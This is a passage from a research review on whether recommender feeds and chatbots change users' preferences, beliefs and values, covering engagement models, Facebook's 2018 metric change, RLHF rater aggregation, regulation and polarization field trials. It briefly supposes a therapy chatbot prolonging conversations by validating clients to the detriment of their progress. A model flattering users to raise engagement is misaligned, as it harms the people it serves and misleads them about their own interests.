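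Even with a clear bend, the cause would be uncertain. If a new version is better at some tasks and refuses others, people would bring it different requests whether or not it had learned anything from earlier users. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor record of what they believe, because someone who asks for help with an essay on religion may be doing homework. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Randomised experiments on chatbot users can test much more directly how conversations affect people, which is one half of the loop.

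### From beliefs about a fact to values

The theorem concerns beliefs about a fact. It assumes a quantity that exists independently of what anyone thinks, measurements that track it, and a single right answer for everyone. People disagree about whether values have any of these features. Someone who thinks there are moral truths could read the measurements as moral experience and keep the theorem as it stands, but for someone who doesn't, the word "false" in its conclusion wouldn't apply to values.

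A more modest interpretation is that each person is trying to work out what she would value on reflection. Her evidence includes how her choices turn out, how she feels about them later, and what a chatbot tells her people tend to care about. The problem of double counting carries over fairly well to this case. If she leans towards a quiet life, says so, and then hears the same view from a system that learned it partly from her, she may mistake it for independent confirmation.

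The reassuring half of the theorem doesn't carry over to values, because different people can have different right answers. With 100 people and a trust of 0.08 on each side, which is below the threshold, everyone reaches the truth if they are all estimating the same fact. If each person is estimating her own values instead, her own experience gets only about a third of the weight in her final view, however long she goes on learning. Nearly all of the rest comes from the other 99 people, through the AI. (This calculation extends the model and isn't in the paper.) Her view would still move if her experience changed, so she never locks in, but she settles on a blend of her own values and everyone else's.

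Whether that blend is a loss depends on why people's values differ. If they differ because each person has little experience of life, pooling their values could correct individual mistakes, as pooling measurements does. If they differ because a quiet life suits one person and not her neighbour, other people's experience is evidence about what suits them rather than her. A fall in diversity looks the same in both cases, so a diversity measure like the one Qiu and colleagues used on WildChat could show values converging without showing whether anyone had got their own values wrong.

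## How do people's values shape what gets optimised?

In the models of runaway taste, people's values affect the system in only one way, which is that people react to what they see and the system learns from their reactions. Values also shape what gets optimised more slowly, when users try to train their feeds, managers choose the metric, companies hire raters or write principles for chatbots, and courts and regulators demand changes.

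### Clicks and considered judgements

Recommenders learn mostly from what people do, much of which they do without much thought. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that this produces functional misalignment, a structural mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise and what people want, need or value. She calls it functional because the systems work as their designers intended.

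Lerman relies on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. System 1 reactions come sooner and more often than considered judgements, so they make up most of the log. They also vary less from person to person, which makes them the easiest part of the log to predict. Suppose the viewer of feud clips watches 200 a week and asks herself once a month whether she likes how she spends her evenings. The service records more than 800 reactions that month but nothing of her judgement, unless she deletes the app. Information overload makes the imbalance worse, because people with too much to look at fall back on rules of thumb, which makes them even more predictable.

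The mismatch can occur without personalisation. In Lerman's example, the MusicLab experiment, people listened to unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs took most of the downloads, and different songs became popular when the researchers repeated the experiment. A song's quality, which they measured separately, predicted its popularity poorly.

Lerman's paper builds a framework from earlier findings and doesn't report a new test. Her explanation of why quick reactions dominate the data is plausible, and it doesn't depend on her larger claim that one mechanism lies behind both political polarisation and adolescents' distress. She grants that researchers still dispute whether social media causes that distress. Quick reactions also don't always conflict with considered ones. For example, someone can click instantly on a lecture and later be glad she watched it.

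### When more engagement means less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. The paper compares the company to a party host who notices an empty bowl of chips and refills it, although the guest who emptied it was hoping he would take it away.

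In the model, a user scrolls through a series of items. While she is still interested, each item is worth $\bar{v}$ to her System 2, and each one costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After every item, she stays interested with probability $q$. Her System 1 wants one more item with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. When it does, she watches the next item even if System 2 has had enough. On average, then, she watches $1/(1-q)$ items that she is glad of and $p/(1-p)$ that she isn't. Her expected net utility $S$ and session length $T$ are

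$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first expression is negative, she stays away and both become zero. The table uses the illustrative values $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
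| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the visit from 10 items to 14. One lowers the user's utility by 4 units and the other raises it by 4, and the company can't tell them apart from session length. If it keeps raising moreishness, engagement climbs until a visit lasts 20 items and is worth nothing to her. Any further increase makes her quit, so the company sees its metric improve steadily until it loses one of its heaviest users.

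Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose the value of each item rises with $p$, so that $\bar{v} = 2 + p$. Net utility then peaks at about 14.7, when $p$ is roughly 0.68 and she watches 12 items. Engagement peaks at nearly 30 items, when her net utility is back to zero. The metric is a good guide to her welfare only up to 12 items, and the record of session lengths doesn't show when it becomes a bad one.

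Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is an assumption about welfare rather than a finding. They also assume that the user can estimate the value of a visit, so she never visits when it would leave her worse off. A user who overestimates that value would keep coming back, so the company couldn't learn from her departure that something was wrong.

### Users who train their feeds

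Some users change their behaviour because they know a service learns from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The songs stayed random in every group.

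Participants told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those told about listening time rated 6.4. A group given no information fell in between. The instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, so the drop in the number of songs rated is hard to explain as participants doing what the experimenters seemed to want.

Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the system faster. But the information about signals didn't affect them more strongly than it affected the others, which fits the strategic account less well, because people who expected recommendations had more reason to care which signals counted.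 Cen and colleagues suggest that people already assume that likes matter most.

In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they also behaved strategically on real services. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, expects most users simply to pick what they like best at the time. This is an expectation, whereas the experiment measured behaviour. But the experiment probably made people more strategic than usual, because it drew their attention to the algorithm.

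Strategic behaviour can make the log a better or worse reflection of a person's values. In a simple model in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user avoids clicking on some comedy videos she enjoys because the clicks would distort her later recommendations. This leaves both her and the company better off. Her clicks become a less accurate record of what she enjoys but a more accurate record of what she wants her feed to become. If the company changes its algorithm, though, she may change her strategy, which would make the old data misleading. People also use engagement to express values about what others should see. In a survey of 100 users reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

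### How far ahead a user must look

Users who train a feed give up something now for better recommendations later. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. In his model, the user's deliberate System 2 decides whether to open an item, and their impulsive System 1 determines how long they stay. The algorithm recommends whatever will get the most of the user's time.

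Suppose a viewer watches a tempting clip for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for five. If she opens everything, the algorithm will never recommend the rewarding clip. For the algorithm to favour rewarding clips, she has to refuse more than half of the tempting ones.

Other users can make this harder. If most of them really do prefer the tempting clips, the algorithm will start by treating her as one of them, and partial refusal may not be enough. She then has to refuse tempting clips outright. Write $r_a$ for her reward from a tempting clip and $r_b$ for her reward from a better one. Refusing gives up $r_a$ once and earns $r_b$ on every later recommendation, and this is worthwhile only if the number of recommendations she effectively takes into account is greater than

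$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

A user must look more than five recommendations ahead when the rewards are 10 and 8, and more than ten ahead when they are 10 and 9. If she has less foresight, opening every tempting clip maximises her own discounted reward, so her behaviour ends up serving the algorithm's objective.

Shirali then adds a button that the user can press, with a little effort, to signal that she doesn't want an item. If that effort is 1 unit, the five recommendations in the first example become 3.5. The button helps because she can show what she wants and still watch some of the tempting clips, rather than having to refuse everything.

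The model assumes that she knows how much she values each clip, that the algorithm has accurate information about how every type of user behaves, and that it makes full use of the button. According to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the European Commission found that pressing TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough to change what the feed shows. If pressing a button barely affects the ranking, the user gets little benefit for the effort.

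### Facebook's change of objective in 2018

Managers can build a value directly into the objective. On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for well-being, while passive reading and watching may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

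To optimise this value, the company had to turn it into numbers. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe the scoring system in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30, with multipliers that depended on the relationship between the people involved. Before multipliers, a post with 100 likes scored 100, while one with 10 likes and 10 long, furious comments scored 310. According to the documents, the company also wanted to reverse a decline in commenting and original posts, so the new metric served a commercial aim as well as the stated one.

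Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading furthest. According to an internal Facebook report, a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. This is the party's own account, and parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone. Still, it shows how an optimiser can end up rewarding something different from the value it was meant to promote. Facebook rewarded comments as a sign of friendship, parties posted material that drew angry comments, and the metric counted those comments as meaningful interactions.

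Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021) that Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. In 2021, Facebook also began to rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

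Advertisers have a narrower influence. In 2017, several large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after their ads appeared beside extremist videos. YouTube then tightened its rules on which videos could earn ad revenue. This changed what creators had reason to make, even where the ranking objective stayed the same.

### Raters and written principles

When a chatbot is trained with RLHF, the raters' choices determine the reward. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. The researchers acknowledged that the resulting model reflected the preferences of these contractors and of the staff who wrote their instructions.

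The usual method makes disagreement disappear. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model fits this with a score difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Training then multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.85/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If that model gave both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the fully trained model gives answer A about 4,800 times for every B. The minority had 30% of the votes and gets almost none of the answers. (The numbers are for illustration.)

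*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The comparison can't separate the influence of the raters from that of the companies' instructions.

Written principles shift the choice of what to optimise from raters to the people who write the principles. In Anthropic's constitutional method, a model compares answers against a list of principles, and its judgements replace human ratings of harmlessness. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles. The public's list and the company's own overlapped by about half. A list is easier to inspect and dispute than thousands of ratings, but the model still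 interprets words such as "harmful" in ways it has learned from earlier data.

Both methods usually take a preference at face value. Shirali notes that training methods for language models commonly assume that people's choices match their true interests. His example is a therapy chatbot that could prolong conversations by validating the client's feelings, even if this delays progress.

### Courts and regulators

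When users can't steer a system and its managers won't change it, people can turn to the law. On 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026), a Los Angeles jury decided against Meta and YouTube in the first trial over claims that social media companies had designed addictive products. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Damages make a design more expensive to keep without setting requirements for its replacement.

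In August, Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, and promised changes to Instagram and Facebook. In September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits for teenagers. A New Mexico judge imposed a larger penalty of $25 billion on Meta in October, but it concerned data privacy and hate speech, not addictive design.

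The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission issued findings under the Act about TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The remedies quoted in Computer Weekly's *European Commission* included disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective screen-time breaks. In July, the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*).

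On 6 November, the European Commission objected in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the content is about sadness or body image. Khaleej Times reported that the Commission suggested TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users explicitly say they want.

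| Action in 2026 | Status | What it requires or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, Meta and YouTube | Upheld by the trial judge in June | Damages, no set design |
| State settlements, Meta | Agreed | Changes to Instagram and Facebook |
| Alabama settlement, TikTok | Agreed | Time limits and other restrictions for teenagers |
| EU findings on TikTok, February | Preliminary | An end to infinite scroll, and screen-time breaks |
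| EU findings on Meta, July | Preliminary | An end to autoplay and infinite scroll |
| EU findings on TikTok, November | Preliminary | Ranking without viewing time |

The European findings don't yet require TikTok or Meta to change anything. Both companies can contest them, and only a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that lasting reform needs clear, binding rules for the whole industry.

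In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a screen-time break lowers $p$ because it gives System 2 a chance to stop. If it cut $p$ from 0.8 to 0.5, the visit in the table would shrink from 14 items to 11, and the user's net utility would rise from 6 to 9. But a company that still optimised viewing time would have reason to make up the lost time by looking for clips that are more moreish. Ranking without viewing time removes that reason, at least until the company optimises some other form of engagement instead.

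### When the values have already changed

Surveys, buttons, complaints and lawsuits can correct a proxy only while people still object to what it has produced. Lerman notes that exposure to algorithms may reshape people's values and sense of identity, which the models of inconsistent preferences leave out. The two 14-item rows in the table of visits could describe the same viewer at different times. In January she regrets the last four clips and might press a button or support a new law, but by December she is glad she watched all fourteen. A survey would then come back positive even if the feed had caused the change, as in the example of happiness and beauty, so a company that replaced watch time with her stated preferences would keep showing her the same clips.

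A change in people's values can show up in clicks, ratings and laws at different times. Clicks can reflect a new taste within days. Raters who use chatbots every day may bring tastes formed by earlier models to the next round of comparisons. Laws change more slowly, so they can preserve a judgement that users no longer share.

Value capture requires a change in people's standards, not only in their behaviour. The internal Facebook report also recorded that many European parties, including some that had turned sharply negative, worried about the long-term effects on democracy. They had adapted their posts to the metric but kept their standards for a good campaign, so they still had an objection to pass on. Value capture would remove that objection. For example, a new campaign manager might take 500 angry comments as proof that a post had worked, and so see nothing to object to.

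## Have recommendation feeds changed what people want and believe?

Most field experiments on feeds concern American politics, where surveys have tracked attitudes since the 1970s. People often use these experiments to support three different claims. The first is that feeds show people things they say they don't want. The second is that feeds change people's attitudes, such as how they feel about the other party or what they think of a war. The third is that feeds change people's values, the standards by which they would judge both the feed and their own attitudes. There is fairly good evidence that feeds show people political posts they don't want and some evidence of small effects on attitudes, but hardly anyone has measured values.

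Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.03 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and a shift of 0.12 SD moves them to the 55th.

### Tweets that people say they don't want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

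Users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 SD higher overall than the chronological ones, but rated its political choices 0.18 SD lower. These political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 SD), and the algorithm's choices left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the service. The algorithm therefore succeeded by that measure, even though users would have picked different political tweets.

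A feed might be angry only because of the accounts a person chose to follow. Comparing it with chronological tweets from those same accounts controls for this, but only partly, because people are more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility overall, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side, but hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. So a stated preference isn't necessarily a value either, because someone can believe in hearing both sides and still say no to each tweet from the side they dislike.

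The audit recorded reactions to single tweets at one point, so it can't show lasting change. If anything, the low ratings suggest that the feed had not made these regular users want its political tweets. Similarly, the borderline videos in Kalimeris and colleagues' Facebook experiment seem to have gone beyond what viewers wanted. The Twitter users might still have wanted such tweets even less if they had never used Twitter.

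### Switching the algorithm off

Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to let outside academics test changes to Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication, but the project's independent observer complained that the company had set the agenda.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report a trial that replaced people's ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. People spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the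 other one).

Algorithms could still influence participants who had a chronological feed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that these participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. They also kept seeing posts from friends who still had algorithmically ranked feeds.

A second trial tested the idea that feeds polarize people by surrounding them with their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The trial included 23,377 people, and the treatment again lasted three months. Like-minded sources made up 36% of what treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12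 standard deviations or more on each.

People also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. If the feed had been sustaining an artificial taste for such posts, one might expect that taste to fade as people saw fewer of them. This is weak evidence against that explanation, though, because the posts still shown after the demotion may have been the most appealing ones.

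In a third trial, Facebook removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Princeton's school of public affairs reports that the trial included about 23,000 people and that polarization did not change (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Users without reshares scored 0.07 standard deviations lower on news knowledge.

That figure comes from tecunningham (2023), a blog post that also works out how small an effect the three Facebook trials could have found. On affective polarization the margin of error was about 0.03 SD. Participants had been in the trials for only about a month and a half, on average, when they answered the questions. Over the previous 40 years, affective polarization in the US had risen by about 1.1 SD. At a steady pace, that is roughly 0.003 SD in a month and a half. So even if Facebook's feed were causing all of the growth, a trial that stopped the growth without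 reversing it would have produced an effect about a ninth the size of the margin of error. (The calculation of the monthly pace is not in the post.)

The trials are therefore evidence against the claim that Facebook's ranking keeps people hostile from week to week, so that a different ranking would soon calm them. They provide very little evidence about slow change. tecunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media is 10 to 20 times what such trials would measure, because they changed only part of what individual users saw, for a few weeks, and left their friends' feeds alone. An effect of 0.03 SD would then imply a total of 0.3 to 0.6 SD, between a quarter and just over half of the rise since the late 1970s. tecunningham also claims that the results are compatible with social media having caused the entire rise, but that would require a larger multiplier.

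Long-run trends are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that social media is the main cause of polarization. Polarization in the US was rising two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and many other countries have had no similar rise.

Some researchers have gone further and paid people to leave Facebook. In a month-long trial by Allcott and colleagues (2020), leaving lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD. But tecunningham points out that about half of the effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party. Without that question, the effect was no longer significant, and the two measures of feelings towards the parties did not clearly change. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues,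 2024) reports a similar trial during the 2022 French presidential election, in which people who left Facebook were happier but knew less about politics.

### Switching the algorithm on

Participants in the Meta trials had already been exposed to the algorithm. If it had changed them early on, removing it would not necessarily change them back. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off on X (formerly Twitter), where users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of these users had previously been using the chronological feed.

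Among those roughly 1,200 people, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Among the other 3,750 or so, switching the algorithm off moved these opinions by only 0.017 SD, indistinguishable from zero. This group was three times as large, so a lack of data can't explain the contrast.

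Gauthier and colleagues explain it by the accounts people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and showed far fewer posts from news organisations. About 12% of those who switched to it went on to follow conservative accounts, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. Their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, so they would still have seen much of what the algorithm had introduced them to if they had switched back.

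Of these trials, this one comes closest to observing the feedback loop in one person, because the feed changed what people did, and what they did changed their feed. But the researchers did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same person, so they inferred the persistence by comparing different people. Those who had been on the chronological feed had actively chosen it and may react to an algorithm differently from other users. The result held after adjustment for age, education and other recorded differences, but the adjustment could not cover relevant differences that were not recorded. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. An algorithm that promoted different content, or the same one in another year, might not have moved anyone in this direction.

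Affective polarization and party identification did not change in either direction.

### Changing what the algorithm puts first

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes could cancel out. On Facebook, for instance, it showed users less uncivil content but more political content. Browser extensions let researchers change only one kind of content in a feed, without needing the company's permission.

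For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to alter people's feeds on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A revised report appeared in Science as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features lower in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. Including the control groups, 1,256 people completed the study.

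The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be as low as 0.15 points. The findings are more credible because the two halves of the experiment moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, and because most participants noticed no difference in their feeds.

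Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects with three years or more of the national trend. Nobody measured whether the warmth lasted, so this comparison conveys the size of the effects but doesn't show that a week of gentler posts undoes three years of change. Anger and sadness shifted by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 when the researchers asked during scrolling, but the survey afterwards found no significant difference.

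*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran for much longer, between September 2024 and February 2025. It assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. One ranking moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A third added news from 95 credible outlets.

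Across the five rankings, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. Time spent per day fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rankings had no effect on well-being or news knowledge. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still got the ordinary feed there.

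People on the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on social media. A feed can therefore improve an attitude, by the researchers' standards, while pleasing its users less. In the Twitter audit, users didn't want the political tweets they were shown, and the tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. Researchers have to measure separately whether people want what a feed shows them and whether it changes their attitudes.

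The proofs about influence incentives assume that the changed person yields more reward, but neither of these two experiments found clear evidence that an engagement optimiser would gain by polarizing people. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, whichever way they moved the hostile posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

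### Bots and viewers on YouTube

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues noted that most people who see extreme content on YouTube seem to reach it by routes other than recommendations. Viewers' own demand is therefore a serious alternative to the explanation many people worry about, that recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos step by step.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two with "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that first copied a real user's viewing history. Some bots then kept copying the user, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than those that kept copying the user.

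This counts against the claim that YouTube's recommender was pushing people beyond what they would choose. The study can't show whether earlier recommendations had shaped those choices, since a bot has no tastes to change. Qiu and colleagues' review of research on echo chambers cites it both among the trials that found echo chambers and among the opposing findings.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people instead of bots. They built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real videos and slanted the recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on viewers' policy attitudes in the short term.

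### Why the results seem to disagree

Set side by side, the trials that measured affective polarization disagree less than their headlines suggest.

| Trial | Platform | Treatment lasted | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Chronological order | Not significant |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | Not measurable |
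| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm on, or off | None, but switching on moved policy opinions 0.12 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 7 days | Fewer, or more, hostile political posts | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer, or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Down 0.027 SD |

The effect Stray and colleagues found is smaller than the margin of error in the Facebook trials. If those trials had changed polarization by the same amount, the result would probably not have been statistically significant. A paper that reports no effect and one that reports reduced polarization can therefore be describing effects of the same size.

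The treatments also differed in how directly they reduced exposure to hostile content. Piccardi and colleagues cut that exposure by 91%. Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources. Only about 7% of the posts a typical Facebook user saw were political, so most of what they removed was probably family news, jokes and the like.

It is harder to tell whether these effects keep growing. In the toy model of taste drift, the first few months looked much the same whether taste would level off or grow without limit. The field results leave a similar question open. Seven days of treatment moved feelings by about 2 points, and several months of a different treatment moved them by about 1.5. If small daily effects added up, the longer trial should have found a much larger change. Stray and colleagues suspect that their effect had already levelled off, which would be evidence against runaway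 drift, at least for this attitude. But the two trials used different rankings, platforms and questions, and no trial has followed one treatment long enough to show how its effect changes over time.

All of these trials also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Writers and politicians kept posting what the ordinary algorithm rewarded, and participants kept talking to friends who saw the ordinary feed. If people learn from likes to write with more outrage, as Brady and colleagues' findings suggest, a trial on readers leaves that effect in place for both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them can't measure it. Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall further if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, because creators would adapt. That is a reasonable guess, though creators could also learn to imitate the signs of compassion that a classifier detects.

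### From opinions to values

The X trial shows that seven weeks of a ranked feed can change opinions, but it is less clear whether the feed changed what people want. Following a new account doesn't necessarily reflect a new preference, because a user who had always liked blunt conservative commentary may just have discovered someone who provides it. To tell discovery from a change of taste, researchers would have to show the same unfamiliar accounts to people from both groups and see whether those who had used the algorithm liked them more.

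Inferring a change in values from a change in opinions is harder still. After seven weeks, participants gave more priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime. A participant could give the same survey answers for either of two reasons. She might now care less about fairness to migrants, which would be a change in her values. Or she might have the same values but, after reading forty posts about the border, believe, correctly or not, that the situation is worse than she had thought.

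Party identification, which is more lasting than an opinion about a court case, didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, says in its summary that such identities may take far longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. This is a fair reading, so the lack of an effect is poor evidence either that values are safe or that they are changing slowly. Party identity also isn't quite a value, since people can keep the party and change what they expect of it.

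The evidence still counts against the strongest claims about feeds. If a change in ranking could rapidly remake people's political feelings, trials with more than 20,000 participants would have detected it. Cutting like-minded posts by a third should also have made people noticeably more moderate if those posts were keeping them extreme. But none of these studies would have detected a slow change in values over ten years of use, or a change that happened in a person's first months on a platform and then lasted.

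### A trial that could observe the whole loop

Longer trials are possible because companies can keep some users on an old design while everyone else gets the new one. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes requiring platforms to run such holdout experiments for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit to independent audits. A year would be enough to see whether an effect grows, levels off or fades. A platform's large number of users would also make small effects easier to detect. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 17,000 people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD, and about 157,000 in each for 0.01 SD.

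An ordinary holdout would still miss half of the loop, the effect that changes in users have on what the company optimises next. The held-out users have friends on the new design, and the company trains its model on everyone, so changes in a few users hardly affect it. To observe this effect, the company would have to assign whole communities with few outside ties, such as separate towns or language groups, to each design, and include the people who write posts as well as those who read them.

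In some communities, the company would regularly retrain the ranking model on the community's own behaviour. In others, it would use a model with the same proxy objective, trained only on data recorded before the trial. An optimiser would act on both groups, but people's changed behaviour would alter it only in the first. If tastes drifted further in that group, the difference would measure how much this feedback adds to the drift. Some participants should be new to the platform, since long-standing users may already have changed.

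The surveys would need to cover more than attitudes. At the start, researchers could ask people how they hope their tastes and habits will develop, and what changes they would regret. During the year, they could offer choices outside the feed, such as a free subscription to one of several unfamiliar magazines, to see whether new tastes carry over. At the end, they could show each person her original answers alongside a record of how her feed had changed, and ask which changes in herself she endorses. Everyone would then spend a few months on the same chronological feed, with the accounts they followed reset to the original list, so that any remaining differences would be in the people and not in their feeds.

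## Do conversations with chatbots change what people value?

Researchers can study chatbots without a platform's cooperation. They can choose the prompt, decide who talks to which version, and ask about values a minute after the conversation ends. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured how chatbots affect people's moral judgements, value priorities, attachment to the chatbot and choice of whom to confide in. Of these, only value priorities come close to what a person would call her values, and the effect on them disappeared fastest.

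### A chatbot prompted to persuade

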